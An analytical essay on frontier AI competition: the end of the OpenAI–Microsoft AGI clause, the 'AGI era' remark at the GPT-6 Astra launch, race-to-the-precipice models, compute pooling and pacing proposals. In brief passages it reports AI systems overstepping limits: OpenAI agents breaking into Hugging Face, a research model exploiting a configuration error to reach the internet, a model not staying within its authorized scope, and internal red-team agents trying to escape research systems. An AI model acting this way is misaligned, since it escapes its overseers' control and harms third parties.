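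Microsoft could have been an unusually strong fast follower, since it is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. The October terms allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds". OpenAI described the thresholds as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today", but published no number and did not explain what would happen if Microsoft crossed one. The thresholds are most naturally read as upper limits on compute.

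A ceiling that high would not have restricted Microsoft in 2025, but it might have within a few years. If the ceiling was ten times the size of the largest training systems, and those systems kept growing as fast as OpenAI's total compute had (about 17-fold in two years), they would have reached it around mid-2027. The agreement would then have restricted a company with plenty of chips at about the time some forecasters expect research to speed up.

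A declaration would have removed that ceiling, which gave OpenAI one reason to wait. The ceiling applied only until AGI was "declared", but Microsoft's research rights lasted until the panel had "verified" it. If these terms are read literally, an announcement by OpenAI would have let Microsoft train larger models while the panel was still deliberating, with continued access to the research methods. The full contract may have dealt with this gap.

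OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI sooner. Its revenue share with Microsoft also lasted until the panel verified AGI, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) puts OpenAI's payments at 20% of revenue. On its third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion, that would be about $2 billion, or nearly a fifth of its reported operating loss that quarter. The net gain would have been smaller, because Microsoft was paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and those payments would presumably have stopped too.

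The companies said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved had not changed. OpenAI's October announcement did not include the definition, so it is unclear whether the panel would have applied the profit test, the charter's wording or something else.

#### The end of the clause

Two months after the joint statement, the companies dropped the clause. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same new terms on April 27. Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but other companies can now have one. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

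Willison and most news reports take that last phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The published terms do not mention the panel, the research rights or the compute thresholds, so an outsider cannot tell whether Microsoft can still use OpenAI's research methods. That right is the part of the old agreement that would matter most in a race.

The negotiations seem to have started over sales. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information, OpenAI planned to offer products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this would break the existing contract. OpenAI won the freedom to sell elsewhere, which was one of the main things declaring AGI would have given it. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity but no longer had to fear that a panel's verdict would cut off its income.

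Under these terms, neither company gains from an early or late declaration of AGI. If OpenAI's sales grow fast enough, it can still reach the cap and stop paying before 2030, whether or not AGI has been declared.

### The "AGI era" remark

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, about four months after the clause ended. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman told journalists he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him, via the Washington Post, as saying "I think we're there."

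Brockman did not present this as a formal declaration by the company. When a journalist asked whether it was one, he replied that the term "AGI" no longer had a contractual trigger and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The exchange comes from a report in The New Stack, which Siegler quotes at length in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI was in the AGI era now "in some ways", and that the model that crossed most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the next one. OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize, he said, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he singled out Astra's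 ability to operate a computer as a possible start of the era.

Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said when asked that declaring AGI would have no significance, and he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by* quotes him from an earlier podcast, where he proposed agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far.

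#### Whether Astra qualifies

Brockman pointed to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, wraps standard software around each model. Astra scored 62.7% with that software and 99.9% with OpenAI software that improved the model's memory. The foundation called this meaningful progress but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

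Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the test measures only how well a system reasons about and adapts to new problems, which is a small part of human intelligence. He said he would be amazed if Astra matched every human cognitive ability, and he expected people to find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. By that standard, a model with one persistent weakness isn't AGI, however useful it is.

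Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reaches the opposite verdict with less demanding criteria, which the research and consulting firm had published in August 2025. Forrester looks for software that can learn new skills, build its own tools and collaborate. In its view, Astra clearly builds tools, since it wrote its own code libraries during the ARC games. Astra learns only within a single session and is weakest at collaboration. Forrester concludes that Astra has just reached the first of four stages of AGI, in which a system still works within one domain and under close supervision.

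Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells OpenAI its chips, announced on September 6 that "AGI has arrived" without defining it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester complains that Marcus also changes the standard, because he helped write one definition and then argued from a much harder list of requirements he had drawn up for a bet.

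OpenAI's definitions do not settle whether Astra is AGI. Besides the charter's wording, the company has described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans OpenAI means, at what tasks, and with which tools. She also objects to using economic value as the threshold, because what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She concludes that nobody can show that Astra is AGI, since there is no stable definition to test it against.

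A year earlier, under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have had to put its claim before a panel, and exclusivity, research access and billions of dollars would have depended on the decision. Astra would have done badly on a strict reading of the reported profit test, because OpenAI was losing about as much each quarter as it took in. Brockman probably found it easier to speak so loosely because the clause had ended and what he said had no effect on the contract.

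### What a declaration could still set off

Declaring AGI no longer changes the contract, but it might still lead OpenAI to help a competitor, investors to provide more money, rivals to hurry, or governments to step in. Some of these responses would speed up development and some would slow it down.

#### The promise to help a rival

In its charter, OpenAI worries that the late stages of AGI development could become a race that leaves too little time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company commits "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

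In late June 2026, the charter on OpenAI's website still contained its promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) had reported in April that OpenAI would no longer do so, because a new statement of principles did not repeat the promise. In that statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. This is a weaker commitment, since OpenAI could cooperate for a while and then go back to competing. But Altman does not say that the principles replace the charter, so the two documents do not fully support Euronews' conclusion.

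The promise applies only if another project gets close before OpenAI does. If OpenAI declares that it already has AGI, no other project can meet that condition for the same milestone, so the declaration would weaken the promise, at least on its literal wording. The promise would be more likely to apply if Anthropic credibly claimed to be two years from AGI, but OpenAI would still decide whether Anthropic was close enough, value-aligned and safety-conscious.

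If OpenAI kept its promise, the remaining project would have one less competitor and so less reason to cut corners. But it could also move faster if OpenAI's assistance included chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, roughly 2.5 times what Anthropic had alone. With fully automated research and λ at 0.6, as in the two-developer calculation above, a target that would take Anthropic 12 months alone would take about 7 months with both companies' chips. The charter doesn't require OpenAI to hand over its chips, though, and helping only with safety research would have a very different effect.

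OpenAI's behavior since September looks more like ordinary competition. Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes them as preferring an ecosystem where many companies can succeed, rather than a race with a "sole winner". They want developers to compete and agree on common safety standards, which is hard to reconcile with a promise that one developer will stop competing.

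#### What investors expect

If investors believe a company has AGI, they may expect much larger profits from it and pay more for its shares. The company could then raise money on better terms and order more chips. Walsh agrees with Altman that AGI is a marketing term but thinks OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising funds. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Brockman spoke, so it had an obvious reason to encourage the idea.

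OpenAI's valuation rose. Information Age put it at more than $852 billion in September, and Blake's report on the third-quarter results put it near $1.4 trillion. But OpenAI also had a new flagship model and growing revenue, and either could have raised the valuation without Brockman's mention of AGI. The available figures do not separate these effects.

The AGI label doesn't seem to have helped much with customers, since OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly stalled that autumn. A declaration can also set expectations that the product fails to meet. Siegler makes this complaint about Astra, saying that AGI is supposedly here but his computer still can't arrange to get his mother home from the airport. An investor who expected AGI to be enormously profitable might be similarly disappointed by a quarterly loss of $10.9 billion.

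#### What rivals do

A rival that believes the decisive period has begun might move chips from serving customers to research, shorten its safety tests or release a model early. This is the most direct way for a declaration to speed up the race, even if the declaration is false. A rival could also decide that it has lost and look for a niche, or push for an agreement that slows everyone down.

Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of the Astra launch. Companies prepare such releases over months, so these updates cannot have been a response to OpenAI's remark that week.

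The best-documented reactions over the next three months were instead to slow down. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, and that Amodei called for slower development in September and for legislation in November. OpenAI itself had paused training of its most capable models in September.

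These events followed the remark, but other causes explain them better. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. The record is also incomplete, because a company that moved chips to research in September would have had no reason to announce it.

#### What governments do

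A government might respond to a declaration of AGI by requiring approval for the next model, which would slow development. Or it might decide that the country must not lose the race, and help its companies get land, power and chips. The response depends on whether officials worry more about the technology itself or about who gets it first.

Declaring AGI has little effect under existing rules. According to The Next Web, an American executive order from June 2026 lets developers give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or advance clearance. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the order covers. In Europe, the Commission can evaluate a model already on the market if its documentation is inadequate or a scientific panel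 raises an alert. A company's statement about AGI does not trigger any of these steps.

American officials had also reviewed Astra before Brockman spoke, so his remark could not have caused the review. According to him, they found nothing that OpenAI needed to change. The review system was voluntary, so this was not an approval.

A more specific label had much larger effects inside OpenAI. In August, OpenAI shifted chips away from Astra-class models because of a possible "critical" rating for hacking. It also slowed the release to add safety tests and kept Astra's most advanced cyber functions from most customers. OpenAI's internal policy ties each rating to particular precautions, but neither the published Microsoft terms nor the charter requires staff to do anything differently once the company has AGI.

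#### A different kind of trigger

In their November post, Altman and Brockman propose something closer to that policy for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI treats perplexity as its closest equivalent to an IQ score for models. The conditions for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

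Unlike AGI, perplexity can at least be expressed as a number, but comparing developers would require them all to score the same text in the same way. A model can become much better at research through reinforcement learning or better tools without predicting text any better, so perplexity might miss some of the progress that matters most in a race. OpenAI suggests combining it with other evaluations, and the thresholds would probably depend heavily on which ones are used.

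The proposal also reverses the incentive in the old clause. OpenAI stood to gain money and secrecy by declaring AGI early, so Microsoft had good reason to want an independent panel. A developer that crosses one of the new thresholds would take on extra duties, which gives it a reason to understate its score or delay reporting it. An outside check would be just as necessary, but it would look for low or late scores instead of early declarations.

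### Declaring AGI and automating research

The charter's definition of AGI covers most economically valuable work, including law, accounting and sales. Automating AI research requires a much narrower set of skills, so research could speed up before anyone could plausibly declare AGI. A developer could also declare AGI before research speeds up much. Its model might do most office work better than people but still need them to choose research directions, or the developer might have too few chips for experiments to make much faster progress.

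The equation for automated research in the two-developer calculation has no term for whether a company calls its model AGI. A declaration can affect the pace of research only indirectly, for example by helping the company raise money for chips or by leading a government to restrict training.

These indirect effects are usually slower and smaller than the effect of automation itself. Suppose a declaration persuades investors to pay to double OpenAI's compute. With λ at 0.6, research would go about 1.5 times as fast, but only after the chips had arrived, and a large data center takes one to two years to build. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that full automation would make research eight times as fast almost at once, on chips the developer already has.

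In his interview, Brockman describes automation changing the pace of work without anyone declaring AGI. The team designing OpenAI's Jalapeño chip had about a month left before a deadline when a model produced some useful optimizations. The engineers could check that the results were correct, so they spent the month letting the model find more and put off studying how they worked. They later discovered that many of the optimizations had been on their own list, but that they would never have got to them. This is one anecdote from an executive promoting his company's models, but the gain in output would have been the same whatever anyone called the model.

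Siegler makes a similar point about the Astra launch. OpenAI mentioned at the launch that Astra was its first release for which earlier models had played a significant role in supervising training. The remark got much less attention than Brockman's closing line, but Siegler thinks this use of models would matter far more than any declaration of AGI if it continued and accelerated.

Even if Astra is AGI, OpenAI is still short of chips. It limited Astra's first release partly to give itself time to add computing capacity, because the model is so large. Brockman described the company as "compute bottlenecked" and gave this as one reason for canceling Sora, its video product. He added that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development", which would limit a developer however many chips it had.

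Outsiders may not learn when research has become fully automated. The old clause gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI, because an announcement could free it from obligations to Microsoft. A company that has just automated its research would gain nothing comparable from announcing it. The news would alert rivals, attract thieves and perhaps invite regulation, when a few months of secret work could produce as much progress as years of ordinary research. The company might still tell investors if it needed their money. Otherwise, the first outside sign could be a series of models that improve faster than expected from the number of chips the company is known to have.

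## How developers may compete once research is automated

If a developer keeps its progress secret, its rivals have to guess how close the race is, and their guesses may affect how much risk they take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

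A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. Let s be the leader's safety, meaning its chance of avoiding a disaster, and let e be the enmity between the teams. To overtake, the second team must set its safety at least Δ below the leader's, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s × (1 − e). The second team does better by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader can't be any safer than that without giving it a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of a disaster is 40%. If enmity rises to 1, the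 chance of a disaster rises to 70%.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. At this scale, the best possible team leads the worst possible team by as much as a team would gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
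|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The chance of disaster rises with the number of teams and with the hostility between them. It is lowest when no team knows how capable any of the teams are, including itself, because then no team has a particular reason to think it must cut corners on safety to win.

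Later models complicate the result about information. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects. This may be because, as in the 2013 model, a leader can take fewer risks if it learns that its rival is far behind but has to take more if it learns that the rival is close. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. Automated research could produce that kind of race if r is above 1, because a developer a few months behind would then have much worse software.

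### Whether leaders or followers invest more

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety but not how much they spend. Economists have argued for decades about whether the leader or a challenger has more reason to spend on research.

*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) explains one reason challengers may have a stronger incentive to innovate than the leader. Suppose the leading developer earns $10 billion a year from its current model, and a new model would earn $15 billion a year and make the old one worthless. The leader would gain only $5 billion a year by inventing the new model, while a challenger with no sales would gain $15 billion. Economists call this the replacement effect.

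Gilbert and Newbery had reached the opposite conclusion in 1982 for inventions that a company is sure to get if it spends enough. If the old model would still sell, the leader might earn $15 billion a year with both models. If a challenger had the new one instead, each company might earn $6 billion. The leader would therefore pay up to $9 billion a year to get the new model first, and the challenger only up to $6 billion.

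*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) showed that uncertainty can reverse this result. If more spending makes an early discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it, the leader has less reason to hurry than the challenger, because it keeps earning money from its old product until someone succeeds. In Reinganum's model, the leader invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time.

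In *Innovation by Leaders*, Etro finds that the leader invests more than any outsider if anyone can enter the race and the leader can commit itself to its research spending. In contrast, *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) lists three empirical studies in which companies that were behind invested to catch up. Gilbert concludes that economists have many models and need to know which one fits a given market.

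According to his survey, A has one clear advantage, which is that a better production process is worth more to a company that produces more. If A has twice as many customers as B, a method that cuts the cost of running a model by 20% saves A twice as much.

The size of the gap may matter more than who is ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues first consider a market too small to support two research programs, where a company's chance of success depends only on how long it has been working. A company that starts slightly earlier always remains more likely to win, so its rival gives up at once, even though the rival could have won by luck.

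The rival stays in the race if it has a chance to become the favorite, either by finishing an early stage of the research first or by speeding up before the leader notices. In these versions, companies compete hard while they are close, and the rival drops out if it falls too far behind. By this logic, B might keep racing with half of A's compute but give up on the frontier with a tenth of it.

A leader could also try to persuade a follower to stop racing. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The leader can't credibly promise to keep paying money instead, because it could stop once the follower had fallen too far behind to be a threat. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the agreement. But when the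 winner's reward is very large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

### What changes when researchers run on chips

Most of these models assume that a company's ability to do research is fixed or grows slowly with experience, but a developer with automated research can increase it within days by renting more chips. In the simplest model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a late starter can never catch up because every company works at the same intensity. With automated research, a late starter could catch up if it had twice as many chips as the leader, but would fall further behind if it had a tenth as many.

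A developer that stops its research can also return to the race later, because it still has its chips. In the meantime, it can use them to serve customers or rent them to a rival, as SpaceX has done. The leader therefore cannot assume that it has won just because a large rival has stopped its research. Fudenberg and colleagues instead assume that a company that stops has to leave for good.

Developers may find it harder to see what their rivals are doing. A company that hired 10,000 researchers would attract attention, but if it moved 10,000 chips from serving customers to running automated researchers, outsiders might notice only stricter usage limits. Fudenberg and colleagues find that a delay in observing rivals keeps the race competitive, because a follower can get ahead before the leader responds. Developers might also move chips to research because they suspect that a rival already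 has.

A patent race ends with one discovery, and the patent protects the winner. AI developers get little such protection, and each discovery can make the next one easier. The replacement effect is therefore probably weak. A leader that held back a better model to protect its current sales would soon lose those sales to a rival.

In the 2013 model, complete safety always means giving up the same amount of capability. After automation, a developer would give up more by running a two-week test, because a rival could do far more research in that time. However, AI systems can do some safety research themselves, so developers can also use chips for precautions. If A has twice as many research chips as B, it can use half of them for safety and still match B's research on capabilities. Some safety work cannot be sped up with more chips, such as having people watch how a model behaves over several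 months.

### Moving chips from customers to research

Suppose A has 200,000 chips, B has 100,000, and both use half of them to serve customers. If B raises its research share to 90%, it has 90,000 research chips against A's 100,000, which almost eliminates its disadvantage. But A can do the same within days. With λ at 0.6, both would then do research about 1.4 times as fast as before, and A would again have twice as many research chips as B. Each would also have moved four fifths of its customer-serving chips to research and lost the income they earned.

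A developer gains the most from moving chips to research when its rival can't do the same. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025, while Anthropic used about two thirds in the first half of 2026. If each raised that share to 90%, OpenAI's research would run about 1.4 times as fast and Anthropic's only about 1.2 times as fast.

OpenAI might be able to afford this for a while. If its revenue of about $10 billion a quarter fell by four fifths and its other finances stayed the same, its yearly cash burn would rise from $45 billion to about $77 billion. The $130 billion on its balance sheet would last about 20 months, or less if its compute payments kept growing. Anthropic would have more trouble, because it relies on sales to meet most of its compute commitments.

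Companies that own chips could also stop renting them to rival developers and use them for their own research. Google, for example, could move chips from Anthropic to DeepMind when its contracts with Anthropic allow it. Automated research makes this more tempting, because a chip that runs an AI researcher could become worth more to Google than the rent.

IFP, an American policy think tank, suggests that the government identify the kinds of automated research that carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. A developer that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff away from that research and into serving customers, building applications or making research safer.

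If A moved half its research chips to customers, its research would slow to about 66% of its earlier pace, but it could sell more. Its compute lead would then earn money that A could later spend on more chips. B would gain in the short run if it ignored the policy. IFP wants to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage, so the incentive would have to be strong enough to influence the less cautious ones.

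### Pooling compute

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, because a race with fewer teams is usually safer. In their model, going from five teams to two reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 42% when enmity between teams is 0.5 and every team knows the others' capabilities.

A merger between AI developers would combine their chips, which can change who is ahead. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, 1.6 times as many as OpenAI. All five large American developers together had 6.1 million, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI. If research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power λ, and λ is 0.6, a joint project of all five would do research about 2.1 times as fast as OpenAI. The gain might be larger, because separate companies repeat many of each other's experiments.

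Developers left out of a merger would lose the most. SpaceXAI had about a third as much compute as OpenAI, but it would have only a ninth as much as the other four developers if they merged. If the merged company could reach a target in 12 months, SpaceXAI would need almost four years.

Competition authorities might object. Gilbert reports that American agencies challenged 109 mergers between 2000 and 2003 and cited effects on innovation in 41 of them. The companies also use different kinds of chips, which would be hard to combine in a single training run, though each kind could run AI researchers separately.

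A government could overcome some of these obstacles by creating a national project. The five American developers had about 38% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, nearly four times the share that the AI Futures Project imagined for a merged Chinese effort in 2027. A joint American project would have no domestic competitor pushing it to cut corners, but it would also leave fewer independent companies to expose its mistakes or limit its power. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could already weaken the checks that companies, states and branches of government place on one another.

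Other countries might see such a project as a threat. If merging five teams into two also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster in the 2013 model would stay at 67%.

### Slowing down

OpenAI and Anthropic held back compute or models in 2026 that they could have used to compete. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible hacking abilities as reasons for greater caution. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, and Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that it also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) states that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August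 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices.

OpenAI paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on October 1. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, which revealed several previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI has since blocked internet access. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and by late October they had not verified the company's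 fixes.

OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

The developer with the most chips therefore won't necessarily do the fastest research. But these pauses had little effect on the competition between developers. In August, OpenAI moved most of the affected chips to other models, and a developer that drops a release loses sales but doesn't necessarily slow its research.

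Similar delays would put a developer much further behind after automation. The table shows how much a rival would improve its algorithmic efficiency during each delay, at today's rate of about threefold a year and at eight times that pace.

| Delay | Example | Rival's gain at today's pace | Rival's gain at eight times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | OpenAI's September pause | 1.03-fold | 1.3-fold |
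| 14 days | Anthropic's trial waiting period | 1.04-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6 weeks | Anthropic's delay to its next model | 1.13-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 90 days | longest initial waiting period Amodei proposes | 1.3-fold | 8.7-fold |

A developer would usually lose less than its rival gained, because most of these delays let it continue some of its research.

#### Calls for a common pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for a common pace. The 2013 model has the same problem, since each team would prefer everyone to take more care but has a strong reason not to do so alone.

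In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. China called the idea of slowing down a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

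On September 29, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. This was much weaker than an agreement to develop AI at a common pace. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) describes it as a form of self-policing. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that expected to win by moving faster would still be free to try.

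On November 30, Amodei (2026) asked for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, before a developer may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Safety research would be exempt. Amodei also wants regulators to block the training or use of models above certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match. He prefers this to a limit on compute.

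Anthropic is trying a weaker version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve the capabilities of future models. It has also delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay.

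#### How limits change the value of chips

A waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. Suppose A's extra chips let it build a new generation every two months, while B needs three. If each must then wait another three months before using the new model for research, and older models achieve little in the meantime, A's cycle takes five months and B's takes six. A would then be 1.2 times as fast as B, down from 1.5 times without the wait. With a 14-day wait, A would still be about 1.4 times as fast.

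In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that a 14-day wait for each generation of AI is hopelessly short. He supposes that AI might need only six more generations to become dangerously capable. Six 14-day waits would add just 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

A limit on compute would restrict the developer with the most compute first, so smaller developers would gain from it. A capability threshold would also stop that developer first, and a smaller one could catch up while it waited. The next advantage would go to whichever developer first convinced the regulator that its model was safe. The developer with the most compute could still use its extra chips to run more safety research, which could help it do that.

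Any of these rules would work differently if they applied only in one country. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's lag of 6–7 months would be 13–14 months if its developers could not build on American advances. Limits on compute or automated research would probably reduce the American lead but not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes many times more compute than the last, so giving up half the chips would reduce the lead by much less than half.

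Longer delays before release might not reduce the American lead, because Chinese developers would have to wait for new models to learn from. But American developers would keep improving their models in private, so ChinaTalk does not count release delays as a true slowdown. The estimate also depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American models compared with rumors, staff and stolen secrets, which would still reach them during the delay.

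Some critics reject even a slower race. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei replies that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### Whether a large lead makes caution easier

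In the 2013 model, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so a leader that is far enough ahead can take every precaution. Anthropic argues similarly for a large American lead over China. It says a close race would push companies to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them, and that China would be more willing to discuss safety if it were well behind. IFP also wants to extend the American lead, mainly to gain time.

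A large lead could also make rivals more desperate. Chan and colleagues, like Alexander, warn that states might act preemptively to stop another state from gaining a decisive advantage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race between states in which the follower usually avoids a risky technology until it catches up, but may gamble on it if the two are bitter enemies and it is capable enough. Even a leader with time to test its own model can't make its rival do the same.

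How a leader gets ahead may matter as much as how far ahead it is. Suppose export controls increase its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also anger the follower, raising enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. In the 2013 model, the leader's safety then falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. That export controls would anger China this much is a guess, but its reaction to the September proposals suggests that it already doubts American motives.

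A company that tries to get a lead may also encourage others to race. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he says it races toward superintelligence in order to set a good example. He thinks it could set the same example from second place.

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that it dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a partial test of the 2013 model and fits it closely, because a company known for its caution decided that it could stop only if it was well ahead. But a company can always claim that its lead is too small, so the new condition is easy to avoid.

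Later events fit less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026 even though they were close competitors. OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, so continuing could have led to another break-in at another company. Anthropic says that no incident caused its November delay, but it had just raised $81.3 billion by going public, which made a delay easier to afford. Evidently, developers can pause for a few weeks with a small lead or none. They may need a much larger lead to pause for six months, especially if a rival's research is moving eight times as fast as today.
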